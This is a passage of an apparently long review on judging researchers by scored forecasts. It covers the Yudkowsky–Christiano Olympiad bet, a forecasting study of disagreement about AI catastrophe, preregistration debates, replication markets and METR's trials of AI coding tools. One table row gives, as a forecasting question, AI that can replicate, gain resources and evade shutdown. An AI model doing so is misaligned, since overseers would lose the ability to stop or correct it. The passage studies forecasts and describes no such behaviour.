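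So Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Scored as single forecasts, Yudkowsky's would receive a Brier penalty of 0.71 and Christiano's 0.85. An observer who had trusted the two equally would now have reason to favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, since he had given the event twice the probability. Had no AI won gold, the observer would have favored Christiano by only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano set out these ratios beforehand but then partly withdrew them, because neither man had thought about the question for long and a few hours' guesswork is a noisy guide to anyone's deeper views. A play-money market about the bet gave a higher estimate, and one early trader reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%.

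Christiano said in advance that he expected a gold medal to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He also called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on whether trends in AI can be extrapolated or whether progress is continuous in areas where many people compete, which were closer to what he and Yudkowsky had been arguing about. Many other questions did bear on those issues, but the two couldn't find one on which they disagreed.

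Even this question was an imperfect measure of what Christiano believed. He was more confident that the hardest Olympiad problems, especially those that fit no standard type, would be very hard for machines. But a gold medal sometimes takes only four correct solutions out of six, and in a lucky year several problems might suit a computer, so he had to raise his probability for gold. He also put 4% on an AI solving the "hardest" problem, which he identified by a rule that usually chose problem 6 and under some conditions problem 3. Commenters soon objected that some problems that are hard for students are easy for machines, and one pointed to a 2005 problem that a program with the right tool could prove in one line. Christiano conceded that this might well be right.

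The deadline also caused confusion. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market on the bet, Christiano explained that both men had at some point spoken of the end of 2025, while the definition he later adopted required the AI to exist before that summer's contest. The two sides needed years of clarifications even though a medal in a famous competition is about as clearly defined as events in AI forecasting get.

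### A systematic search for better questions

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, organized a much more thorough search than Yudkowsky and Christiano's, which helps test whether the two just didn't look hard enough. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI, mainly safety researchers, and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated on a private forum and met on video calls in pairs, one from each side, where each had to summarize the other's view. A survey at the end showed that both groups could state the other side's arguments well.

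The groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic initially gave a probability of 0.1%, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether any event before 2030 could bring the two sides together. With the participants they came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts, then developed four topics further for forecasts that took about an hour. Each participant gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe given that "yes". The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe after a "no" from the other numbers. A good question in this sense has to be reasonably uncertain and has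 to change people's estimates when the answer arrives. Some of the median forecasts were:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of "yes": worried / skeptical | Worried group's risk after "yes" / "no" | Skeptics' risk after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
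| US economy grows at least 4% a year on average | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Of these questions, the one about evaluators would bring the groups closest together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one skeptic and one worried participant, learning the answer would shrink the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If evaluators did find such abilities, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

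The question about required testing failed for a different reason. The two groups gave it very different probabilities, so the answer will make one of them look much better at forecasting AI policy, but it would not change either group's median estimate of catastrophe. Yudkowsky took a similar view of a machine-learning question in the LessWrong discussion where Shah wrote. Another researcher had given an example of an informative experiment, a test of whether larger models cope better with data unlike their training data. Experts had disagreed about what it would show, and the researcher himself had guessed wrong. Yudkowsky answered that neither result had any clear relevance to alignment as he understood it. A question can help settle a dispute only if the two sides forecast it differently and accept that the answer matters.

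Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. These people were alignment researchers for the worried group and superforecasters for the skeptics. Participants presumably expected them to change their minds only for good reasons. But such a forecast is checked against people's opinions, so the assessment again depends on judgment. A question about explosive economic growth was even more informative for the worried group, but it resolves in 2070.

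The 5% figure needs some care because small expected movements are partly a consequence of the skeptics' low starting estimates. If a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% thought there was more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, today's estimate would already have to exceed 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also didn't ask what would happen if several events occurred together, and they allow that better questions may exist. They had few participants, whom they had picked for disagreeing strongly.

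Part of the disagreement is also about events too distant for any near-term question to test. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, 40% among the worried participants and 30% among the skeptics. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

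### When a biased sample still exposes bad judgment

Defenders of scored records can reply that some people get even easy questions wrong, and that these mistakes can be strong evidence of bad judgment, although correct answers are only weak evidence of good judgment. Suppose that good researchers answer an easy question correctly 95% of the time and poor ones 80% of the time. Good researchers are then only about 1.2 times as likely as poor ones to answer correctly, but poor researchers are 4 times as likely to answer incorrectly, and 64 times as likely to get three independent questions wrong.

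Part of this reply needs no assumption about the questions that never resolve. If outcomes settle 60% of a researcher's judgments and she is right on only half of those, she can't be right on more than 70% overall, even if she is right on all the rest. But this guarantee is weak. Arithmetic alone can show that one researcher is better overall than another only if she leads by more than 67 percentage points on the settled judgments. For any realistic lead, the reply depends on researchers having the same strengths and weaknesses on the judgments that don't resolve as on those that do.

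Poor judgment on checkable questions is most plausibly a sign of poor judgment on uncheckable ones when the same habit or theory lies behind both. Someone whose 95% forecasts come true 60% of the time is probably also too sure about the distant future, where she hasn't been able to check her forecasts against outcomes. Christiano accepted this kind of inference before he lost the bet. He thought he understood the near future well enough to be justified in finding a gold medal surprising, and said that being wrong would be general evidence that his error bars were too narrow.

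Good judgment on checkable questions is much less likely to carry over to uncheckable ones when the two call for different skills. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win its first Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2035, and AI experts expected 2030. Both dates were too late, the superforecasters' by ten years. These errors are a reason to trust both groups less on the pace of AI in mathematics, and perhaps on the pace of AI generally. They have less bearing on whether an AI far more capable than people would want to kill them, or could, and the skeptics in the 2023 project doubted both.

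The reply also fails if people can avoid the questions that would expose them. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, which abilities AI would gain on the way to human level, he said that nothing much came to mind and that his model of the future wasn't generally supposed to produce such predictions. He may be right about that, but a person who makes no near-term forecasts can't get any wrong, and observers have to judge his long-range claims without a record. A miss is therefore most likely to come to light when someone other than the forecaster picks the questions, before anyone knows which results will be published.

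## The case that accurate prediction is the wrong target

Even if outcomes eventually settled every research judgment, a record of accurate forecasts might still miss what research is for. In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch (1996) imagines that an alien scientist gives humanity an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. The oracle would have a perfect Brier score of 0. Engineers could describe a new spaceship to it and learn that the ship would explode on takeoff, but they would have to create the design and work out the reason for the explosion themselves. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would save people from running experiments but would not replace theories.

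Deutsch accepts that scientists need predictions to choose between theories, but he thinks they reject most theories before testing them. Nobody has checked whether eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, because nobody has explained how it could. If he is right, researchers need good explanations and a sense of which questions are worth asking, and their forecasts could improve while they lost both.

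### Registering a prediction from a weak theory

Psychologists have had a version of this argument about preregistration. Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, reject the claims that preregistration solves statistical problems, such as the growing risk of a false positive when researchers run many tests, and that it nudges researchers to think harder about their theories. They reply that a statistical test is informative about a theory only if the statistical model matches what the theory implies, and that in psychology the match is usually poor, which registering the test doesn't fix. Researchers whose registered prediction fails may well think harder, but preregistration doesn't show them how to build a better theory.

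Their example is someone who predicts the result of an experiment at random and happens to be right. Nobody would rely on this "theory" for the next experiment, even if the guess had been registered beforehand. In *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020), Andrew Gelman endorses a similar point and adds a real case. A preregistered study reported that everyday exposure to inequality makes people less willing to support a redistributive policy in public. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Gelman considers the result consistent with noise and blames the weak theory behind the study.

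In *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a psychologist who has long promoted preregistration, answered an early version of the paper sentence by sentence. He agreed that preregistration doesn't make up for weak theory, but said its purpose is to stop researchers from unwittingly steering an analysis towards the hypothesis they like. He compared it to counterbalancing, the practice of varying the order of an experiment's conditions between participants. People can counterbalance a bad experiment too, and nobody considers that a reason to reject counterbalancing. He also pointed out that astrophysicists still hide data from their analysts to prevent bias, even though their theories are much stronger than those in psychology. *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (Nosek, Beck and colleagues, 2019) lists three aims for preregistration, and none of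 them involves improving theories either.

Donkin and Szollosi replied in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that a study can be bad because it lacks counterbalancing but never because it lacks preregistration. They also doubted that an unbiased statistic is worth much without a theory. If someone finds a strong correlation between two columns of an unlabeled dataset, nobody can say where to expect it again without knowing what the columns measure and where the data came from. They argued that researchers can test an explanation they thought of after seeing the results, as long as it has further implications that existing observations could contradict.

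Wagenmakers seems right about bias and his critics seem right about theory, and the two points are compatible. But the objection that a correct prediction could be a random guess is weaker against scored forecasts than against preregistration, because a long run of successes, like Peter's with the coin, rules out the luck that could explain a single registered prediction. It is much harder to tell from a record whether a reliably accurate forecaster understands why the predictions are right. The Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science needs theory development before preregistration* warns that an explanation can fit toy problems in the laboratory and fail on realistic ones, like a multiplier that works for 2 × 50 but not for 86 × 27. If all the scored questions resemble 2 × 50, the record will not reveal that failure.

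### Accurate forecasts without understanding, and the reverse

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of the planets almost perfectly because he had found that they move in ellipses, but he couldn't explain why they do. Newton's laws later explained it, and they also solved problems that Kepler's ellipses couldn't. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI system that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on simulated solar systems until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in systems it hadn't been trained on. Then they trained it a little further to state the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples, but this one gave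 poor answers. The laws of gravity its answers implied made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

This failure isn't inevitable. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position follows approximately from its last two:

$$x_{t+1} \approx 2x_t - x_{t-1} + a(x_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where *a* is the acceleration that gravity causes and Δ*t* is the time between observations. A network that sees only two past positions therefore has to learn something equivalent to *a*, whereas a network with a long history can fit an ellipse to it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports this pattern in experiments: transformers with a history of two positions learned a Newtonian model and those with long histories learned a Keplerian one. Observers who saw only good orbit forecasts would not know which of the two they had.

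People who rely on a forecast often need to know the reason behind it. Deutsch's example is a forecast of wind, which calls for more precautions if it is based on a distant hurricane than if it is based on a nearby area of high pressure.

Good explanations don't guarantee accurate forecasts, because the system may be noisy. If two parents each carry one copy of the gene for a recessive disease, each child has a 25% chance of inheriting the disease. A geneticist understands exactly why, but her expected Brier score for these children is 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19, and learning more genetics won't improve a forecast made from the parents' genes alone. A clerk who knew no genetics but had counted the sick children in thousands of these families would get the same score. But if only one parent carried the gene, the geneticist could work out that the risk is practically zero, while the clerk would have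 to count the sick children in a new set of families.

Forecasters can also be accurate by predicting things nobody needed to know. Someone who gives a 99% chance that the grass cure will fail will almost certainly be right, and would then receive a Brier penalty of only 0.0001. A hundred similar forecasts about other absurd cures would give them an excellent record without producing any useful knowledge.

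### Foregone results and informative ones

Since forecasters score better on easy questions, researchers who forecast their own experiments can improve their records by choosing ones with foregone results. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives an event probability *p*, her expected logarithmic penalty, with logarithms to base 2, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is also the formula for entropy, the standard measure of how much information, in bits, the forecaster can expect to gain from learning the answer. An honest forecaster's expected penalty on the logarithmic score is therefore exactly the amount that she expects to learn:

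| Forecast | Expected Brier penalty | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.72 bits |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.29 bits |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.08 bits |

A laboratory that rewards raw accuracy encourages its researchers to choose experiments whose results they can already predict, and they learn less from those experiments. They gain about as much information from 12 experiments with 99% forecasts as from one with a 50% forecast.

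Scoring forecasters against a reference forecast removes much of the incentive to choose easy questions. If the reference is 99% and the event occurs, even a forecast of 100% improves on the reference's Brier penalty by only 0.0001. This scoring still gives researchers no credit for choosing an important question.

An uncertain result isn't always worth having either. A coin toss provides a full bit of information, and nobody learns anything from it about the world beyond the coin. What researchers usually want is information about which theory is right, and for that they have to subtract the uncertainty that would remain if they already knew the right theory:

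$$\text{information about the theories} = H(\text{overall forecast}) - \text{average } H(\text{forecast under each theory}).$$

Suppose two theories are equally credible, and the event has a 90% chance under one and a 10% chance under the other. The overall forecast is 50%, and the experiment is expected to provide 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the theories. If both theories imply 50%, the overall forecast is the same but the experiment provides no information about them. A forecast near 50% is therefore only a rough sign of a good experiment. The formula also leaves out the stakes. A trial with a 5% chance of finding a cure may be well worth running, even though its result is expected to provide only 0.29 bits.

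There is less evidence on whether researchers respond to such incentives by asking duller questions. For *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025) surveyed 519 researchers, 86% of whom had preregistered at least one study. About two-thirds viewed the practice favorably, but a significant share expected it to make research less creative. These are opinions, and they concern analysis plans rather than scored forecasts.

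### Scoring an explanation by the forecasts it improves

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, try to bring explanation and prediction together. They give an explanation credit if it helps a forecaster predict the result of a new experiment. In their studies, an AI agent looked at a machine-learning model and a planned change to it, and explained what the change would do and why. A separate session of an AI system then forecast how much the change would improve or worsen the model's performance. It made this forecast under three conditions: with only a description of the model and the change, with the description and the matched explanation, and with the description and a substituted explanation that the agent had written for another case. Ning and colleagues compared the average errors:

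$$\text{gain over description} = \text{error}_{\text{description}} - \text{error}_{\text{matched}}$$

$$\text{gain over substitute} = \text{error}_{\text{substituted}} - \text{error}_{\text{matched}}$$

If both are positive, the explanation has added something that the forecaster couldn't get from the description or from an explanation of a different case.

One example, which they picked before seeing the results, concerned a model that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. The planned change was to describe each molecule by larger fragments. The agent predicted that the model's score would fall by 0.010 because the model would confuse some of these fragments with each other. The substituted explanation came from a run with the same change but a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. In that run, the agent had predicted a rise of 0.012 because larger fragments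 would capture ring structures better. The score actually fell by 0.020. The forecaster predicted a fall of 0.003 from the description alone, a fall of 0.013 with the matched explanation and a rise of 0.001 with the substitute. The matched explanation clearly helped here, but an agent that gives opposite reasons for the same change probably doesn't understand it very well.

Over all 336 experiments, the explanations did not reliably help. The table gives the average errors in the three main studies and, in the last row, a check on the method:

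| Experiments | Description only | Matched explanation | Substituted explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 small controlled tasks (accuracy, percentage points) | 3.09 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| 72 toxicity tasks (ranking score, 0 to 1) | 0.0206 | 0.0204 | 0.0202 |
| 144 tasks on public datasets (skill score) | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.084 |
| 40 tasks with a known mechanism (accuracy, percentage points) | 6.39 | 3.80 | 8.15 |

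None of the differences in the first three rows is distinguishable from zero. Matched explanations did beat substituted ones on another measure, log loss, in the controlled tasks (0.191 against 0.241, 95% interval for the gain 0.002 to 0.108), but their advantage over the description alone could have been chance. They also led the forecaster to give ranges more than nine times as wide. The wider ranges contained the true result only slightly more often, 51% of the time instead of 49%, and the target was 80%.

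In the toxicity tasks, explanations made the forecaster more consistent but not more accurate. Two forecasts of the same experiment differed by 0.0100 on average with the description alone, by 0.0036 with the matched explanation, and by 0.0041 with a substitute written for another run. Agreement between repeated forecasts was therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy in these tasks.

The tasks in the last row show that the forecaster could use a good explanation when it had one. The planned change, letting a model use squared terms, raised accuracy by 11.4 points when the true pattern was curved and lowered it by 1.1 points when the pattern was a straight line. The researchers wrote notes that stated which pattern it was. True notes cut the forecaster's error by 2.6 points, and false ones increased it. Because the notes were such a strong hint, this check doesn't show that the method would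 detect a modest improvement.

The agent's own explanations contained much less. In the controlled tasks, 111 explanations gave a direction, and 109 of those predicted an improvement. The 111 predictions were right 58.6% of the time, compared with 57.7% for always predicting an improvement. On the public datasets, the step that converted explanations into a standard form left 78 of the 144 forms empty. Ning and colleagues later gave the full text to a related forecaster and still found no detectable gain.

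Parts of the design make it hard for even a good explanation to score well. The same AI system, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote the explanations and made the main forecasts, so the forecaster may often have been able to work out the same reasons unaided. In the toxicity and public-dataset studies, the substituted explanation came from a run that differed only in its random seed. A correct general account of why the change works would apply equally to both runs, so it would have no advantage over the substitute. Much of the difference between such runs was also noise. In a typical pair of toxicity runs, the effects of the same change differed by 0.0136, compared with a forecasting error of about 0.02.

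The method can also give full credit to a rule like Kepler's, which improves forecasts of one kind of result without explaining it. A better test of understanding is whether an explanation helps with a different problem. Ning and colleagues tried a small version of this test in 30 of the controlled tasks, where the agent also predicted how the effect would change in a follow-up experiment. It chose the right one of four answers 11 times, no better than always giving the most common answer. The method also doesn't measure whether anyone chose a worthwhile experiment. In the toxicity and public-dataset studies, a fixed rotation determined which change to test.

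## How well human researchers forecast results

A scored record is useful only if researchers can forecast results better than a base rate and some of them forecast better than others. The largest body of evidence on this concerns replication, in which a new team repeats a published experiment to see whether it gets the same result.

### Which published findings will replicate

In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled forecasts from four projects that tried to replicate 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Before the results came out, researchers estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate. Replicating usually meant that the new experiment showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The researchers then traded in prediction markets, using tokens to buy contracts that paid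 one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. Someone who believes a finding has an 80% chance of replicating expects to profit by buying below 0.80 tokens, so the final price can serve as the group's estimate of the probability.

| Project | Replicated | Market's average forecast | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 15 of 40 | 56% | 28 | 23 |
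| Economics journals, 2011–2014 | 11 of 18 | 75% | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 11 of 24 | 64% | 18 | 16 |
| *Science* and *Nature*, 2010–2015 | 13 of 21 | 63% | 18 | 18 |

If a forecast of 50% or more counts as a "yes", the markets' forecasts were correct for 73% of the findings and the surveys' for 66%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.29). On two of the projects, giving the same answer for every finding would have done as well or better. Predicting that every economics finding would replicate would also have been correct for 11 of 18. In the first psychology project, predicting that nothing would replicate would have been correct for 25 of 40, two more than the survey.

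Both methods were too optimistic. On average, they gave the findings just over a 60% chance of replicating, but 49% did. The markets were much more reliable when they predicted failure than when they predicted success. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, 28 did, but so did 25 of the 72 they expected to replicate. Some of those 25 may have been real effects that the new experiments missed, because the first two projects chose sample sizes that assumed the published effects weren't exaggerated.

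On average absolute error, the markets were clearly ahead, at 0.384 against 0.423 for the surveys. But absolute error rewards exaggeration, and the market prices were more extreme than the survey averages. The Brier score is a fairer test. Anyone can calculate it from the figures that Gordon and colleagues report, using

$$\text{Brier} = (\bar f-\bar y)^2 + s_f^2 + s_y^2 - 2\,r\,s_f s_y,$$

where *f̄* and *ȳ* are the average forecast and the share of findings that replicated, *s* stands for the standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. This gives about 0.19 for the markets and 0.21 for the surveys, against 0.25 for a constant forecast at the true replication rate. Rescaling both sets of forecasts in hindsight, to remove the optimism and adjust the spread, would bring them to 0.166 and 0.170. The surveys therefore held nearly as much information about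 which findings were solid, and the markets mostly expressed it better. Similarly, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, survey averages and market prices for 41 findings had a correlation of 0.90.

It is less clear how much of this information came from expert judgment. Most papers report a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. Gordon and colleagues found that about 74% of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Those rates imply that a reader who predicted that only the findings in the first group would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. The markets' forecasts did contain a little more information than this, since even a forecast that gave each group its exact replication rate, which nobody knew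 in advance, would have had a slightly worse Brier score of 0.20.

A later project gives less reason to think that experts add much. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes markets whose opening prices came from p-values alone. The opening prices were right 76% of the time, and the prices after trading were right 69% of the time. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the results show no sign that trading helped.

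Those markets belonged to SCORE, a programme of the US defense research agency DARPA on the credibility of social science. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's forecasts on 3,000 papers. One team used surveys and markets, and another had small groups discuss each paper and then combined their estimates mathematically. The markets correctly predicted the result for 73% of the scored papers and the discussion groups for 68%. Given a random pair of papers, one that replicated and one that didn't, each team had a 76% chance of giving the higher probability to the one that replicated. These results cover only 37 high-powered replications, which leaves out nearly 99% of the forecasts. The difference in accuracy between the two teams is therefore about two papers.

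### New experiments

Researchers forecasting a new experiment have no earlier p-value to guide them. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* studied markets on 22 new hypotheses in another DARPA programme, with 39 participants, and found little evidence that researchers could predict the results. Possible reasons include the lack of earlier p-values, the small numbers of hypotheses and participants, and the need to predict the results of Bayesian analyses, which may have been unfamiliar.

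Researchers did much better in *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018). The experiment tested 15 ways to pay or encourage people to do a dull task, pressing two keys alternately. Some conditions changed the payment per point, and others used ideas from behavioral economics and psychology. Academic experts, students and online workers forecast how much effort people would make in each condition. The experts' average forecast was close to the results.

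The experts estimated the amount of effort more accurately than the non-experts, but they ranked the 15 conditions no better. Many decisions depend mainly on the ranking. A company that wants to know which incentive works best could have asked the students, but a researcher deciding how large a sample to recruit would have done better with the experts.

Forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform cover many more kinds of experiment. DellaVigna and Vivalt checked the forecasts for the 66 projects that had reported results. Forecasters expected larger effects than the experiments found, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be large. Forecasts in the replication markets were also too optimistic but informative. A team that expects too large an effect will recruit too few people to detect the real one.

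Social scientists seem to be worse at predicting changes in society than at predicting the results of experiments. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* describes two tournaments in which teams saw past data on a trend and forecast it for each month of the next year. The first had 86 teams, and the second had 120 teams and used newer data. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as repeating the historical mean, or than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public.

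### AI progress and climate technology

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity and the developments that might lead to them. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how they did. Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what then happened on three standard tests for language models and at the Mathematical Olympiad:

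| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because faster progress than expected in language models would raise all of them at once. Multiplying their ratios gives 65 to 1 in favor of the experts over the superforecasters, but this overstates the evidence, which is closer to one large surprise that the experts had thought more likely than the superforecasters had.

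On climate technology, both groups erred in the other direction and expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year; the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

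Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

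### AI tools for programmers

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 that surprised nearly everyone who had forecast it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with AI tools and without them. A simulated coin flip then decided for most tasks whether they could use AI. Economists and machine-learning experts read a description of the trial and forecast its overall result:

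| Forecaster | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the measured result ran from 2% to 39% more time, so all of these forecasts were far outside it. The last forecast in the table is perhaps the most worrying for anyone who relies on experience to correct bad judgment, because the programmers had done the work themselves, some of it with AI and some without, and still believed the tools had saved them time.

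They could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their predicted times had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would speed up or slow down their work. A record of only their time estimates would have made them look like reliable judges of their own work and would not have revealed this mistake.

Most of the experts could earn up to $50 each for accurate forecasts, and the rest up to $100. Becker and colleagues admit that their payment rule was not proper, because payments could not fall below zero. This probably mattered little, since the limit applied only to very large errors.

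Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The forecast of 24% less time, which was badly wrong for early 2025, is compatible with the later result for the original group. Forecasters can be right about the direction of a change but wrong about when it will happen, and a record with a fixed deadline only measures whether they got the timing right.

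METR considers even these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. This is question selection bias again, because programmers kept the tasks on which they expected AI to help most out of the trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, found some sign that such expectations now help predict how much time AI saves. The estimated time saving was 12% on the tasks where programmers had predicted a large benefit and 6% over the whole sample.

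In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way, and expected this to rise to 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the earlier estimates had been, gave the lowest answers of any group. The 2027 figure is a dated forecast, but if the same people judge in 2027 how much more valuable their work has become, the forecast will be checked against another opinion.

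### Does seniority help?

These records offer little support for giving more weight to forecasts from people with higher status. In the effort experiment, DellaVigna and Pope found no correlation between accuracy and an expert's academic rank, citations or field. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that academics on the prediction platform were slightly more accurate than others, but that expertise in a study's own field made no difference. In METR's trial, the machine-learning experts were as inaccurate as the economists.

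In the tournaments on social trends, scientists with expertise in the subject were more accurate, as were those who used simpler models and relied on past data. Expertise may help most when it includes knowing how the numbers being forecast have changed in the past, and less when the experiment is new to everyone. That would also fit the programmers' forecasts, which were fairly accurate for the length of familiar tasks but poor for the effect of an unfamiliar tool.

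### Does accuracy last from one set of questions to the next?

Some people seem to forecast consistently better than others. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who were accurate on one study tended to be accurate on others, strongly enough to identify a group of superforecasters. A panel of motivated repeat forecasters also did better than average. Other repeat forecasters did not, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the panel's accuracy.

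The original superforecasters stayed accurate for two years in a row in geopolitical tournaments, when most observers would have expected their accuracy to fall as their luck ran out. The organizers had put them into elite teams, which probably helped. When superforecasters answered AI and climate questions in 2022, they did as well as the specialists overall, but they gave much lower probabilities than the specialists did to the AI outcomes that occurred.

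Forecasters on the platform who were more confident in their accuracy were less accurate, so confidence is a poor substitute for a record of past predictions. DellaVigna and Pope, however, had found confidence somewhat useful for predicting accuracy in their effort experiment.

Whether forecasting skill persists over longer horizons is still mostly unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so using only the most accurate participants' estimates would barely change the overall estimate of risk. Because nobody can yet score the long-term answers, the finding doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions.

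### Do groups beat individuals?

The most consistent finding is that combined forecasts tend to be more accurate than individual ones. In the effort experiment, the experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was still only weakly better than assuming no change, and it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

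Part of the benefit is a matter of arithmetic. For *n* forecasts *fᵢ* of a quantity *y*, with average *f̄*,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2.$$

When several people forecast the same result, the squared error of their average forecast equals their average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, which measures how much they disagree. If three people forecast 10, 24 and 26 and the answer is 18, their squared errors average 54.7, but their average forecast of 20 has a squared error of 4.

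Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error that all the forecasters share. The experts in METR's trial missed by 57 percentage points or more on average, and asking another thousand people like them would have given a more precise estimate of the same mistaken belief. Past results can help correct a shared error if it is stable. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the average forecast to allow for the usual optimism about effect sizes, and giving more weight to people with good records. That should work for the next social-science experiment if it resembles the last 66. But forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, so a single correction for optimism about technology would have improved the climate forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse.

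## How well AI systems forecast the results of experiments

Questioning experts is slow and expensive, so studies of human forecasters rarely cover many experiments. The replication markets covered 103 findings, and forecasters in METR's trial had one overall result to predict. An AI system can forecast thousands of experiments in a short time, and researchers can use experiments that have already finished, as long as they keep the results from the system. This safeguard is weaker than a prediction dated before the result, because the system may recall the result from its training data or find it online. Researchers therefore look for results published after the system's training data ends, or run new experiments themselves.

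### Choosing the better of two ideas

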